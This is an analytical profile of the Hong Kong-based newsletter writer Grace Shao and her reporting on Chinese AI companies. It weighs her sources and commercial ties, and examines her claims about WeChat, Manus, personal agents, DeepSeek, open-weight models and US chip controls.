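# Grace Shao and AI Proem: Her Reporting on Chinese AI Companies, Competition and Safety

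## Who Grace Shao is and how AI Proem gets its information

Grace Shao is a Canadian technology analyst in Hong Kong who writes AI Proem, an English-language Substack newsletter on the business strategy of AI companies, especially Chinese ones. She also hosts an accompanying podcast. Her readers are mostly investors and people in the technology industry outside China. She previously reported for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and the American business channel CNBC, then worked in corporate communications at Alibaba, one of the companies she now covers. That history helps explain her access to Chinese companies, but it is also a reason to ask how independent she is.

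### The companies and a few terms

Much of Shao's coverage is about three large internet companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which she calls BAT. The B once stood for the search company Baidu, which she thinks has fallen behind. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs the chatbot Doubao, China's most-used AI app according to Fortune (2026), with 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February. Alibaba sells goods and cloud computing and makes the Qwen models. Tencent operates WeChat, the messaging app in which many people in China also pay bills and order food. Among the startups, DeepSeek became the best known abroad when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Several others are called "AI tigers", usually Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Lists of the tigers vary, including Shao's own. In July 2025 she named ByteDance as the fourth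 tiger in an interview and treated the startup Baichuan as a tiger in her newsletter.

The terms "open-weight" and "closed" recur throughout her writing. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers that training produces. People loosely call such models open source, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. A closed model is available only through its developer's app or paid interface. Alibaba offers Qwen models for download, while ByteDance has kept its models largely closed.

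An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. CnTechPost's *Tencent reportedly plans WeChat AI agent to automate daily tasks* (2026) describes a typical example, an assistant inside WeChat that would book a ride or order a meal by operating the small apps, or mini-programs, already in WeChat.

US export controls limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Companies need these chips to train models and to run them for users (inference). The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written by people who attended China's main AI conference that year, found that the shortage of computing power was real and that companies were adapting to it.

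### From finance to newsrooms to Alibaba

Shao studied finance at the University of Alberta, according to SoGal's *Grace Shao*, a short professional biography. She then worked for about six months as an intern analyst at a hedge fund, covering technology, media and telecoms. In *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About*, a 2025 Analyse Asia podcast interview, she recalled discovering at the fund that she "wasn't good with numbers" and liked people and stories better. She has a master's degree from the Global Business Journalism programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing and another in journalism from Columbia.

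Shao's internship at CGTN turned into a full-time job covering economics and trade, according to *Grace Shao's 6 key tips to launch a successful media career*, Tauseef's report on a talk she gave at Tsinghua. She worked for the broadcaster in Shanghai and Beijing. Because she held a Canadian passport, CGTN could hire her only as a "foreign expert", and colleagues sometimes told her to skip meetings meant for Chinese staff and sometimes those meant for foreigners. She says she saw the job as a stepping stone to Bloomberg or CNN, and concedes that she did not fully understand what kind of place CGTN was. In 2019 she moved to CNBC in Singapore, where she spent about a year covering business and technology across Asia with a focus on China.

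She explained that decision to Biyi (2025), in *More Than China Watcher*, an interview series by a former schoolmate. She said newsrooms in China and the West were becoming more political, and covering China for either had become uncomfortable because she felt attached to both places and wanted to write about business. "It wasn't my fight," she said. She also complained to Analyse Asia that after the trade war began in 2018, geopolitics had taken over stories she thought were really about companies.

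At Alibaba she worked in strategic communications, handling corporate public relations and crisis management during what she calls "the most tumultuous years". She then joined a consultancy, where her clients included PayPal and Lenovo. She also founded Proem Communications, an advisory firm that offers companies help with "complex issues, new markets, and reputational risks". She began writing regularly on Substack in the second half of 2024, and was still advising technology companies while running the newsletter when NüVoices (2025) interviewed her the following August.

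Shao told Biyi that it took her years to stop calling herself a journalist. Working inside large technology companies had shown her how little she had understood them as an outside reporter. She now says she writes AI Proem "as a business analyst, not a journalist". In practice, this affects how she presents her opinions. News reporters often look for someone else to voice a view they hold, but Shao says she no longer does this and writes "I think" instead.

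### The newsletter and the podcast

Shao told the interviewer for AI6P's *AISW #058* that she had wanted to use the word "preface" in her newsletter's name, but a popular Hong Kong coffee shop was already using it. She chose "proem", which means the same thing. The name suited a newsletter in which readers would learn the basics along with her. Early on, she described it to the podcast Preparing for AI as primers and explainers on the AI strategies of big technology companies, especially Chinese ones. She says her perspective "isn't actually technical", and she reads a model release for how it affects a company's costs, customers and rivals.

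As of August 2026, Shao said the newsletter had over ten thousand followers, concentrated in American technology, media and finance, and an open rate of about 40 percent. She says its readers include employees of Tencent, Alibaba, Meta, Google and Nvidia, so some of them work at companies she covers. She aims to post at least once a week, but the pace varies. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 198 issues by late November 2026, and the five most recent went back about two months. It also lists three other writers: Rachel, a former editor at Vice China; Ella Zhang, who used to work at a hedge fund; and Alvin W. Graylin, a technology executive turned academic. Since posts are not always Shao's own work, the byline is worth checking before attributing a view to her.

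The podcast began in September 2025 as Differentiated Understanding. AI Proem's launch page, *Differentiated Understanding Podcast Guests*, described a first season in which each guest would look at AI from a different angle, with China as the main subject. The guests included academics, fund managers, technology reporters and staff of Chinese AI companies. In June 2026, Shao announced the new name in *AI Proem Podcast*, along with a second season that would lean towards early-stage investors, founders, researchers and product managers.

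### What her claims rest on

AI Proem does not have a newsroom's layers of checking. Shao told AI6P that she uses chatbots for research, including Kimi for Chinese-language material, and checks the original sources because she does not trust the chatbots' citations. She does not use them to draft, though she sometimes asks one for comments as she would a copy editor. She said that a human editor may have biases, but that an AI tool "doesn't challenge your judgment as much", and that it is good to have one's biases checked. How far to trust a claim in the newsletter therefore depends mostly on where she got it.

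Shao gathers some of her information first-hand by attending conferences and trying products. By autumn 2026 she had spent almost three months with a test version of Xiaowei, Tencent's assistant inside WeChat. These trials are good evidence of what a product did for her, but they don't reliably show how often it fails for other people. In AI Proem's *"Four Tigers" Fate Divides, Big Tech Rejoices, Manus Moves to Singapore* (2025), she reported that she and a few friends had tried MiniMax's agent and found its research and slides about as good as a fresh graduate's. This is a useful impression, but the post describes no fixed tasks or scoring.

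Shao learns things from company staff that no outsider could find by using an app. For AI Proem's *Tencent’s AI Strategy and WAIC Product Launches*, a post from summer 2025, she followed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference remotely and then attended a closed-door event for analysts at Tencent's Hong Kong office. There she learned that Tencent and DeepSeek had no financial relationship when Tencent built DeepSeek's model into its apps, and that the two companies' founders made the decision. Such conversations can show how insiders explain a decision, but they can't establish whether the explanation is complete, because the speakers have an interest in it and readers who don't know their names can't question them.

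The missing names follow from rules she takes seriously. In her Tsinghua talk she told students to keep apart what a source says on the record, what they may use without attribution, what they may not publish at all, and what falls under the Chatham House rule. (Tauseef glosses that last one as complete confidentiality. In its usual form it lets people use what they heard so long as they do not reveal who said it.)

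The same Tencent post shows that this kind of access can yield both company claims and internal criticism. Much of the post relays product claims, including that a coding assistant cut Tencent engineers' average coding time by over 40 percent, but Shao doesn't say who measured this or how. Near the end, she reports that even people inside Tencent sometimes feel the company lacks a high-level strategy.

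To measure scale, she uses figures compiled by others: banks' estimates, stock-exchange data, and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. These figures allow comparisons that conversations cannot support, but they depend on what the compilers chose to count. In her July 2025 post, she used public benchmark rankings to support the case that MiniMax's new model was among the best open-weight ones. The rankings are evidence of the model's ability, but a high score does not show that customers will pay or that MiniMax had a viable business.

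Founders' public statements are evidence of the reasons they are willing to give. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, seldom speaks to the press, and Shao has relied on his few remarks about attracting talent and sharing technology to explain why the company publishes its models. His private motives can only be inferred. Shao can be frank about that limit. She told Analyse Asia "I wish I knew" about why DeepSeek had not released its model before OpenAI.

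Podcast guests bring expertise that Shao does not claim to have. She opened an episode on electric vehicles by stressing that she was not a car person. But each guest gives only one person's account, and some have a commercial interest in what they discuss. Zixuan Li of Z.ai discussed the company's pricing and strategy as it headed towards a stock-market listing, and members of Alibaba's Qoder team talked about their own coding product. Their claims should be attributed to them rather than to Shao. The published transcripts are AI-generated and marked "for reference only", so their exact wording may be inaccurate.

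Some of Shao's writing is opinion, such as her view that talk of a US–China "arms race" in AI is unproductive. Readers can weigh her reasons, but her access to companies does not make this view a reported fact.

### Commercial ties and the case for disclosure

Subscriptions probably bring in little money. Reletter lists every issue as free and puts the number of paid subscribers in the tens. Shao mainly sells her time and knowledge. Paid subscribers can have one-on-one calls with her, and hedge funds and banks book longer sessions. She has spoken at JP Morgan, UBS and Société Générale investment conferences in Hong Kong and Singapore. She also accepts sponsorship from companies whose values fit hers, but says she keeps her editorial work "completely independent".

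Her past employers and clients include Alibaba, its affiliate Ant, the short-video company Kuaishou, and Lenovo, all of which appear in the newsletter. She has a more current connection to Tencent, which gave her early access to Xiaowei. In autumn 2026 she moderated a panel with some of Tencent's telecom clients at the company's summit in Shenzhen. She then published her takeaways from the event and mentioned the panel in the post's opening lines.

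Her consulting also overlaps with what she reports on. In the July 2025 post, she described Chinese companies that set up in Singapore to seem less Chinese to foreign customers and investors, and said many had asked her how to do it better.

None of this shows that a client or host has shaped what Shao writes, and her remarks on Tencent's strategy suggest she will publish unflattering things. Her need for access is a subtler concern. She told Analyse Asia that her work runs as a flywheel: "The better coverage I write, the better access I have." She means that well-informed writing brings knowledgeable people to her, which is surely true. But a company can also withdraw access from a writer it finds hostile, and readers would not know if she had decided against writing a post to avoid that.

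Shao answers doubts of this kind with disclosure. She told Biyi that no one is truly objective, because upbringing, reading and the company people keep all affect how they interpret events, even when the facts are true. She therefore tells readers where she comes from and lets them adjust for it. That is a reasonable case for disclosure, and her newsletter's page does name Alibaba, PayPal, Kuaishou and Lenovo. But she overstates it when she says that writers fool themselves by "pretending that objective truth exists". She had just allowed that facts can be true, and whether Tencent paid DeepSeek does not depend on anyone's upbringing.

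This kind of disclosure helps readers judge her general outlook more than a particular article. A list of former employers helps a reader guess which way she might lean on Alibaba, but it doesn't show whether a company in this week's post is paying for her advice now. Other outlets may also not repeat the disclosure when they quote her. In an article excerpted on Proem's *In the News*, The Wire China cited her warning that it was "really harsh" to call the AI company SenseTime irrelevant, and introduced her as the founder of an industry newsletter.

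## What she has seen and tested: Chinese AI companies, apps and agents

In *A trip to Shanghai's AI mega-conference*, a commentary for Fortune, Shao (2024) wrote that she left that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference "disenchanted." The event had 500 exhibitors and over 300,000 visitors, and more than half the companies there were showing new models. Shao had hoped to see technical progress, but she found that Chinese developers were still catching up with Silicon Valley.

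Most of the generative AI products she saw on the floor were chatbots resembling ChatGPT. The exception was Kuaishou's video generator, Kling, which impressed her. She describes a visitor asking another company's image tool for a brown-haired baby boy in a garden and getting one with bright fuchsia skin and misaligned eyes. She noticed that most of the chatbots required prompts in English, which made her suspect that many of them ran on foreign models. Exhibitors could have had other reasons for demonstrating in English, and she doesn't report asking any of them.

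She based her larger claims on information from outside the hall. The estimate that China was at least two years behind came from Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai. She added that US chip controls were holding developers back, and that the Chinese-language internet gave them too little training data. DeepSeek's release of R1 six months later made the data argument look much weaker. But she had also written that the AI tigers' consumer products were on par with many leading American ones, and that Chinese companies had caught up before. In January 2026, in AI Proem's *Qwen Launches Personal Assistant. Notes From AGI Next Summit*, she called the models of China's big technology companies only "somewhat less capable" than American ones.

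### Three companies, three strategies

In her July 2025 interview with Analyse Asia, Shao compared Alibaba to Microsoft. She said Alibaba's core AI business was cloud computing, and that it sold companies software with AI features that made shops and merchants more efficient. Its consumer products got few resources. She said ByteDance was strong in images and video, and asked who could have better visual data than the owner of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. She thought Kling's success had spurred ByteDance on, a plausible inference from the timing, since the company went quiet for a few months afterwards and then released an impressive series of image and video models.

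Tencent trailed both companies in developing models, but it had WeChat. In the interview, she said the WeChat team had adopted DeepSeek's model and skipped Yuanbao, which she called Tencent's own model. Yuanbao is a chatbot app, and the model Tencent built for it is Hunyuan. Her posts from February 2025 are more accurate. AI Proem's *Why Tencent's Integration of DeepSeek Into its AI App* described Yuanbao as the first major Chinese chatbot to support outside models. *Integration at the Speed of Light* followed within days, when Tencent also put DeepSeek into WeChat, which she says she had predicted. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that selected Yuanbao users could choose between DeepSeek and Hunyuan for their questions.

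She also changed her account of who made the decision. In the interview she attributed it to Tencent's culture of rival teams, each working on its own products, but Tencent employees told her soon afterwards that the two companies' founders had made it. Rivalry between teams doesn't explain a decision made by the founders, though AI Proem does describe such rivalry at Tencent. It compared Tencent to Meta, where WhatsApp and Instagram have separate product teams, and predicted that Tencent's product managers would fight one another for resources.

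Her description of Alibaba soon needed updating too. In January 2026 the company launched an assistant in its Qwen app that could book travel and event tickets, order goods from the shopping site Taobao and pay through Alipay. Shao wrote about it the same day and saw it as a deliberate move towards consumers by a company that had started with business customers. She pointed out that Alibaba already owned or controlled most of the services the assistant needed, while OpenAI had to sign up outside partners one by one. Her list of its features came from Alibaba's announcement, as she had not yet had time to test how well it worked.

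### Why she thought WeChat would win

Shao's case for Tencent rests on what she calls "functional adjacency", the idea that an AI assistant does well when using it resembles something people already do in the app. She had read that Chinese consumers open fewer than ten apps a month, compared with thirty or more in North America and Europe, because WeChat or Alipay handles their messages, bills, transport and meals. An assistant inside a familiar app doesn't have to break into that routine, as a new app would.

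How people use the familiar app also matters. Douyin users swipe through videos, which doesn't lead them to ask a chatbot questions. People already type messages all day on WeChat, so messaging a bot there requires no new habit. WeChat also has a huge store of articles and videos that can be searched only from inside the app, which gives Tencent material its rivals lack.

She concluded from this in July 2025 that Tencent could immediately reach WeChat's 1.2 billion users, and that it was "game over on the consumer end".

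In the same interview, Shao said that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had passed 400 million monthly users after aggressive marketing. She gave no source for the number, but if it was roughly right, a chatbot with poor functional adjacency already had a very large audience. The 1.2 billion figure counted everyone who used WeChat, whether or not they used its AI. In March 2026, Michigan Public (2026) called Doubao China's most popular chatbot.

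In her January 2026 post, Shao credited Doubao with the most consumer volume in China. She didn't mention her earlier verdict, but she changed her argument. She wrote that distribution could bring a company its "first hundred million" users, but could not by itself make them stay, find the product useful or pay for it. This theory is better because it makes functional adjacency a reason that people try an assistant, and leaves open whether they keep using it.

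Giveaways can also get people to try an AI app for the first time. Michigan Public interviewed Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver and loyal Doubao user, who tried Alibaba's Qwen over the Lunar New Year holiday because the company was giving free milk tea to people who ordered through Qwen.

### Where this leaves the startups

Shao thinks Chinese AI startups struggle with consumers, even when their models are good, mainly because a few large companies control the apps people already use. A startup must persuade each user to install and remember something new. Almost all of these startups except DeepSeek also have some financial tie to or partnership with one of the BAT companies, she told Analyse Asia, so a startup's backer may also be its competitor.

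She expects the pressure to push startups into specialised markets. She reported that by January 2026 Baichuan had turned to healthcare, and Zhipu was selling access to its models and courting programmers. MiniMax was strong in models that handle images, sound and video as well as text, and people still associated Moonshot with research and its Kimi models. She quoted Zhipu's chairman, Tang Jie, who warned against choosing a problem that a small technical change can solve, because the companies that make the underlying models will add the feature themselves. Tang thought a lead of even six months could be enough for a startup to survive.

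These four startups are the AI tigers in her 2024 Fortune piece, so she probably made a mistake in 2025 when she named ByteDance as one. The distinction matters for this argument because ByteDance is one of the giants whose reach the startups lack.

### Manus and the move to Singapore

Manus was a startup that won attention abroad without a super-app behind it. Its agent carried out research and other tasks on a computer while the user watched. Shao got early access in 2025 and found it impressive to look at, with "screens going crazy". But when she and her friends used it for research and simple tasks, the results weren't very different from those of OpenAI's o1 or other leading products. (The comparison is loose, since o1 is a model that reasons at length before answering, not an agent.)

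She credited much of Manus's fame to its publicity. One of the founders spoke eloquent English and liked talking to the media, which she considered rare among Chinese AI founders. The company also kept access codes scarce, even for leading international media, so people begged for them. Her interviewer, Bernard Leong, described the product's theatrical appeal in his classes for business leaders, where he would leave Manus working on his phone and reveal the finished result at the end. Shao said none of this meant the product was bad, but her trial is a reason to doubt that Manus was far ahead of its rivals, at least on everyday tasks.

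By the time of the interview, Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Shao said public relations people called this "China shedding", meaning playing down a company's Chinese origins. The label was already in use. The taocomms newsletter post *Manus to Meta* applies it to the fashion retailer Shein, which also moved its headquarters to Singapore.

She attributed the move mostly to conditions in the United States. American investors had pulled back from China, and US rules restricted investment in Chinese AI. Manus had taken money from the American venture capital firm Benchmark, and she believed that private discussions had forced it to leave. More generally, a company that calls itself Singaporean can more easily raise American money and win Western customers, and may attract less scrutiny. Singapore also offered a welcoming government and staff who could speak English to clients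 and Mandarin to engineers in Beijing.

According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the founders of Manus replaced its Beijing-centred structure with a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore. They moved the headquarters in June 2025. Of the 120 staff, they transferred 40 core engineers and laid off the rest.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus. In January, China's commerce ministry began investigating whether the deal broke technology export rules, according to Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026). By March the authorities had summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the parties to undo the purchase. Kam (2026), in *Global China,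 China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*, values the deal at US$2 billion and says the agency cited national security. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

Shao's 2025 explanation left out the Chinese government. She described Singapore as a way past American suspicion, but Beijing could still stop founders at China's border, wherever their company was registered. Fortune (2026) suggested that Manus may not have been strategically important, but that Beijing may have felt it had to respond to such an obvious attempt at "Singapore-washing".

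After the order, Shao refined her view of Singapore-washing but did not reject the strategy. She told Semafor in May 2026 that it was supposed to be "an intentional, operational-level strategy", which many companies had carried out, and not "a last minute step". In her view, the fault lay in how Manus did it. The distinction is fair, but one blocked deal isn't enough evidence that a slower and more thorough move would have satisfied Beijing.

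In October 2026, DoNews' *国内外大厂疯抢Muse入口，但个人Agent仍是伪命题* reported that Manus had just raised 3.3 billion yuan and launched a personal agent called Cue.

### Xiaowei and the personal agents that did not take off

In January 2026, Shao thought China was unusually well placed for agents because its super-apps already had shops, payments and bookings, which an agent would only need to coordinate. But she thought Alibaba's data would be hard to carry across its different apps.

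Tencent began testing such an agent, Xiaowei, in June. The assistant is built into WeChat and takes spoken or typed requests, with a full public release planned for the third quarter (Stanciuc, 2026, *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*). By September, some users could have their Xiaowei contact a friend's Xiaowei, according to TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature* (2026).

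However, the successful agent that autumn was an American one, Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September. It works on its own computer in the cloud, opens websites, fills in forms and keeps going after the user closes the app. Within weeks Shao, who was still testing Xiaowei, published a post titled *Why Are Personal Agents Blowing Up in the US But Not in China?* In the opening lines, which Reletter shows, she writes that she was "very excited when I first got" Xiaowei.

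The data partly supports her premise. DoNews, citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reported that people downloaded Muse five million times in 22 days, while ChatGPT took 56 days to reach that total. But by mid-October, Muse was gaining 62 percent fewer new users a day than at its September peak, and fewer than three million people used it daily after a month. The title of Shao's post also names Instinct, an American startup with 14 employees. Investors had just valued it at $10 billion, but it had not opened its product to the public, so its boom was in valuation rather than public use.

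She was right that little had happened on the Chinese side. The business site Huxiu's *二线厂，更着急做Personal Agent* (2026) reported in November that none of the three big companies had rushed to respond to Muse. ByteDance had not released its personal agent by the end of October, and Alibaba had opened one called Qwen Go to only a small group. Companies with a weaker position in consumer AI, such as Baidu and the payments company Ant, were keener. Later that month, TMTPost's *大厂Personal Agent，到底来不来？* concluded that ByteDance and the others had lost enthusiasm and that there was no sign of a Chinese equivalent of Muse.

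Several writers attributed the gap to how the two countries' internets developed. Capelouto (2026), in *US and China take different approaches to AI agents*, observed that OpenAI and Meta build the assistant first, then have it use other companies' websites. That works where companies have useful websites. A columnist writing as 思想钢印, in *中国互联网最成功的地方，可能恰恰是AI Agent最大的麻烦*, pointed out that the website of Meituan, one of China's largest delivery services, has little more than a link to download its app. In China, an agent must often work inside apps that each have their own logins, face scans and fraud checks. Americans also receive much of their paperwork by email, and sorting email was Muse's most popular use. One user had it work through 12,000 messages in a few days. Chinese consumers seldom use email, so this appealed little to them.

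Companies also keep rival agents out of their apps. In December 2025 ByteDance put its Doubao assistant on a phone, where it could operate other apps for the owner. According to Lawfare, Taobao and Alipay blocked it and WeChat followed, saying that the phone had triggered its security controls. A viral video in which a user found their bank balance visible added to public worries about privacy. The consumer analyst 唐 (2026) concludes in *从Muse看个人Agent的入口之战与中国版Muse的启示* that Tencent's Xiaowei can go only as far as WeChat does. 唐 adds that Chinese rules on personal data and fraud make it hard for any company to hold a user's passwords or act across apps. The American internet is not fully open either, since Amazon banned Muse from its site on 20 September.

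All this complicates the case for functional adjacency. Xiaowei is in the most natural place Shao could have chosen for an assistant. People can talk to it without leaving the app, but errands often require services outside it. Tencent's closed system, which she counted as an advantage in 2025, becomes a limit when the assistant has to buy something from a competitor. Agents can still do useful work within one company's services. DoNews reported that Qwen Go found a delayed flight among a tester's orders and got 70 yuan in compensation from the airline.

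Shao used Xiaowei for three months, much longer than most product reviews take. Her trial can show whether the assistant became a habit for one motivated user after the novelty wore off, which her Manus test could not. But it can't explain why millions of other people did or didn't adopt a personal agent. She was also using a test version that Tencent was still changing, so downloads of a finished American product are a poor comparison. It would be more useful to compare how many people still used Xiaowei and Muse a month after getting them.

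Her question is also specifically about personal agents. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that China deploys AI at a speed and scale "without parallel in the United States". Its example is the rush to install OpenClaw, an agent for people comfortable with technical tools. That rush led Tencent to offer its own versions for personal and workplace use. Both accounts can be true, since enthusiasts and office workers may take up agents quickly while most consumers see little need for one.

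Shao attended AIE Shanghai, an AI meeting, on 5 and 6 November 2026. In the introduction to her post about it, she asks, "Do consumers want efficiency gains?" That is a good question to ask about the super-app theory. 思想钢印 suspects that Muse appeals to Americans partly because so many of their services still involve phone calls and manual paperwork, which Chinese apps removed years ago. Huxiu also describes a startup that switched from consumers to corporate clients because individual users were expensive to attract and unwilling to pay.

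## Her explanation of DeepSeek, open-weight models and chip controls

Shao treats the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 as the turning point for Chinese AI, even though the company has no super-app and its founder has little interest in consumers. In 2025, when she explained why DeepSeek and other Chinese labs publish their models, she mostly described what their founders wanted. By August 2026 she was putting far more weight on the shortage of chips.

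### What R1 changed

R1 is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. According to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, it performed on par with o1 at a small fraction of the price.

Shao told Analyse Asia that R1 restored the confidence of a sector that had struggled from 2022 to 2024. Regulators had investigated internet companies over monopolies and data security, the ride-hailing company Didi had faced delisting, and share prices had fallen. Companies cut staff and avoided publicity. After R1, they could talk about their research again. Alibaba could draw attention to Qwen, which its team had been developing long before R1, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) confirms.

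Senior executives in the industry told Shao they were relieved that newspapers such as the Financial Times were again covering their companies as businesses, and not just as a gauge of China's politics or weak consumer spending. She doesn't name the executives, and better press doesn't prove that business improved, but they were well placed to describe the industry's mood.

Shao argued that Chinese investors want proof that an idea works before they fund it, so before R1 many AI startups got little money except from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. In her view, R1 supplied that proof. This is her own inference, and she gave no investment figures, though Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* also described global investors reassessing Chinese technology companies.

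She also thought R1 had challenged the belief that better AI requires ever more chips and money. Investors briefly seemed to agree, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, though its shares recovered part of the fall the next day. But Chinese companies responded to R1 by planning to buy more computing power. They reasoned that if DeepSeek could do this well with relatively few chips, the same methods might achieve much more with tens of thousands. Within weeks, Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade.

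### Her four reasons for open weights

In the same interview, Shao gave four reasons why Chinese labs publish their models. The one with the most direct evidence is the personal belief of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. She said he believes technology improves when more people can examine and build on it, and he wants Chinese innovators to lead the world. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* introduces a translated 2024 interview in which he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also made the commercial argument that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage because competitors catch up.

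Leaked minutes of his July 2026 meeting with investors suggest that he still cares more about research than sales. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says his conviction is hard to doubt, given how much of his own wealth he has put into the company.

Recruitment is another reason, which Liang has given himself. Shao's podcast guest Tiezhen Wang used to work at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He said in AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosystem and the future of AI bootstrapping* that researchers who work on open models keep the public record they would need to return to academia, which they would lose by joining a secretive company. Credit alone may not be enough to keep them, however. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek began seeking outside money in April 2026 partly to keep and recruit researchers.

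Shao also thinks many founders want to prove that Chinese companies can innovate. They were born in the 1980s and 1990s, and people had called the previous generation of entrepreneurs copycats. A published model lets outsiders check what its developers achieved. This reading of the founders' motives is plausible, but in the interview she didn't quote any of them saying it.

Her last reason is distribution. She said founders expect models to become commodities and profit to come from the products built on them. Releasing a model lets other companies bring it to users the lab could not reach itself. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, made a similar point in August 2025, when he said a startup could build a specialised legal agent on his company's K2 model.

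But in March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, Yang said that publishing a leading model would "very likely be irrational" and that laggards were the ones who might do it. This suggests a motive missing from Shao's list. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving its model away, and may get no attention otherwise.

### What customers would pay for

Shao looked at the demand for open models in AI Proem's *Has China Gone All In on Open-Source, Open-Weight, and Why?* in May 2025, after a BBC presenter asked her why DeepSeek had embraced them. Most of the article's data came from the bank Morgan Stanley. Chinese companies held four of the top ten places in Hugging Face's ranking of open-weight models, up from none in late 2023, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models ranked first.

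Morgan Stanley's survey of chief information officers in China found that 83 percent of enterprises preferred open-source models, which they could adapt and run privately. Only 21 percent would pay a premium for closed software. This surprised Shao, who had thought only consumers cared so much about getting things free. She warned that companies selling simple applications built on other people's models might have to accept lower profits.

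Her heading for this part of the post, "No One Wants To Pay", overstates the survey's findings. A company may prefer an open model to keep its data on its own machines, and still pay someone to install and maintain the model. The survey was also about China, so it provides little evidence about customers elsewhere.

Price was DeepSeek's clearest advantage. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Shao quoted DeepSeek's price as about $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. S&P Global put OpenAI's o1 at $15 and $60. At those early 2025 prices, summarising 1,000 reports of 10,000 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens per summary, would have cost $7.69 with DeepSeek and $210 with o1, about 27 times as much.

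Shao reported a smaller gap in August 2026, when she wrote that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60 percent less per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. That makes Luna two and a half times as expensive. The two comparisons involve different kinds of model, so they don't measure a trend precisely, but the early 2025 ratio is a poor guide to current savings.

### From chip controls to open release

The August 2026 figures come from *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China to open vs closed?*, a 2026 Fortune commentary by Shao and Alvin Wang Graylin, a professor of AI and technology policy at the University of Washington. They argue that US export controls kept the best chips from Chinese labs, so the labs had to design more efficient models instead of using more computing power. The labs then published the weights. This let researchers around the world improve the models and foreign cloud companies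 run them, so the labs needed fewer data centres of their own. They see this openness as the result of private companies adapting to a shortage, not as a "grand strategy".

Good evidence supports the link between chip scarcity and efficiency. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a less capable chip than the ones American labs could buy. R1 has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the model's parameters for each request. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) also concluded that the chip shortage had probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese labs later shared.

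The argument that efficiency leads to openness is weaker, since a company can keep an efficient model closed and charge for it. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from India's Takshashila Institution, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) reject the idea that labs publish models because they lack the chips to serve users. If that were the reason, they argue, companies with plenty of computing power would keep their models closed. But Alibaba has the largest cloud infrastructure in China and releases the most open models, and Meta published its Llama models without facing export controls.

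The timing also weakens Shao and Graylin's explanation. The controls were already in force in March 2024, when Yang was defending closed models, and they apply to ByteDance, which still keeps its models largely closed. Baidu switched from closed to open releases without a comparable change in its access to chips. Wang's explanation fits these cases better. He said that before R1, executives thought giving away an expensive model was "crazy", and that they learned from DeepSeek's success that doing so could bring a company attention and customers.

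But Kotasthane and colleagues go too far when they cite spare capacity at Chinese cloud companies to argue that the shortage of computing power for users is largely a myth. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who takes a more convincing middle position. He thinks limited computing power makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

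Shao's earlier explanation is also hard to reconcile with the new one. In 2025 she called openness a personal and philosophical choice for Liang. In 2026 she and Graylin wrote that American policy "forced" Chinese companies into it. Liang may have wanted to publish his models anyway, and scarcity may have added a practical reason, but in that case "forced" is too strong.

The Takshashila paper adds motives that vary by company. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so free models can bring it paying customers, as its chairman, Joe Tsai, has openly said. Free models also put pressure on the prices American labs can charge, and cheap state-backed capital helps Chinese companies bear the cost of offering them. Stanford HAI found that government support contributed substantially to the models' success but was not the only cause. Shao and Graylin may therefore be right that nobody in Beijing planned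 the trend, while understating how much the government has since helped it.

### How open-weight labs make money

In *Part 1*, a spring 2026 AI Proem post on DeepSeek's V4 model, Shao wrote that publishing a model's weights does not give away the computing needed to run it. Most customers do not want to buy chips and maintain a large model themselves, so they pay the developer or a cloud company to do it. She concluded that openness limits what a lab can charge, because customers can always compare its price with the cost of running the model themselves.

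On her podcast, Wang described several ways a lab can make money. It can sell tokens, as Zhipu does, or train custom versions of its model for clients. It can also publish a finished model but charge for the base model, the earlier version that other companies may prefer to adapt. He said a lab also has months to learn how to run its model efficiently before anyone else sees it, and by the time outside companies catch up, it has a new model ready.

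Open releases also save on advertising. Wang said Moonshot used to spend tens of millions of yuan a year promoting Kimi, but new users left quickly. A high benchmark ranking now attracts developers more cheaply.

DeepSeek's finances fit this description. According to the leaked minutes, Liang told investors that business customers were its largest source of revenue, and he seems to have put that revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026. Because anyone can install DeepSeek's models for free, ChinaTalk infers that these customers were buying tokens.

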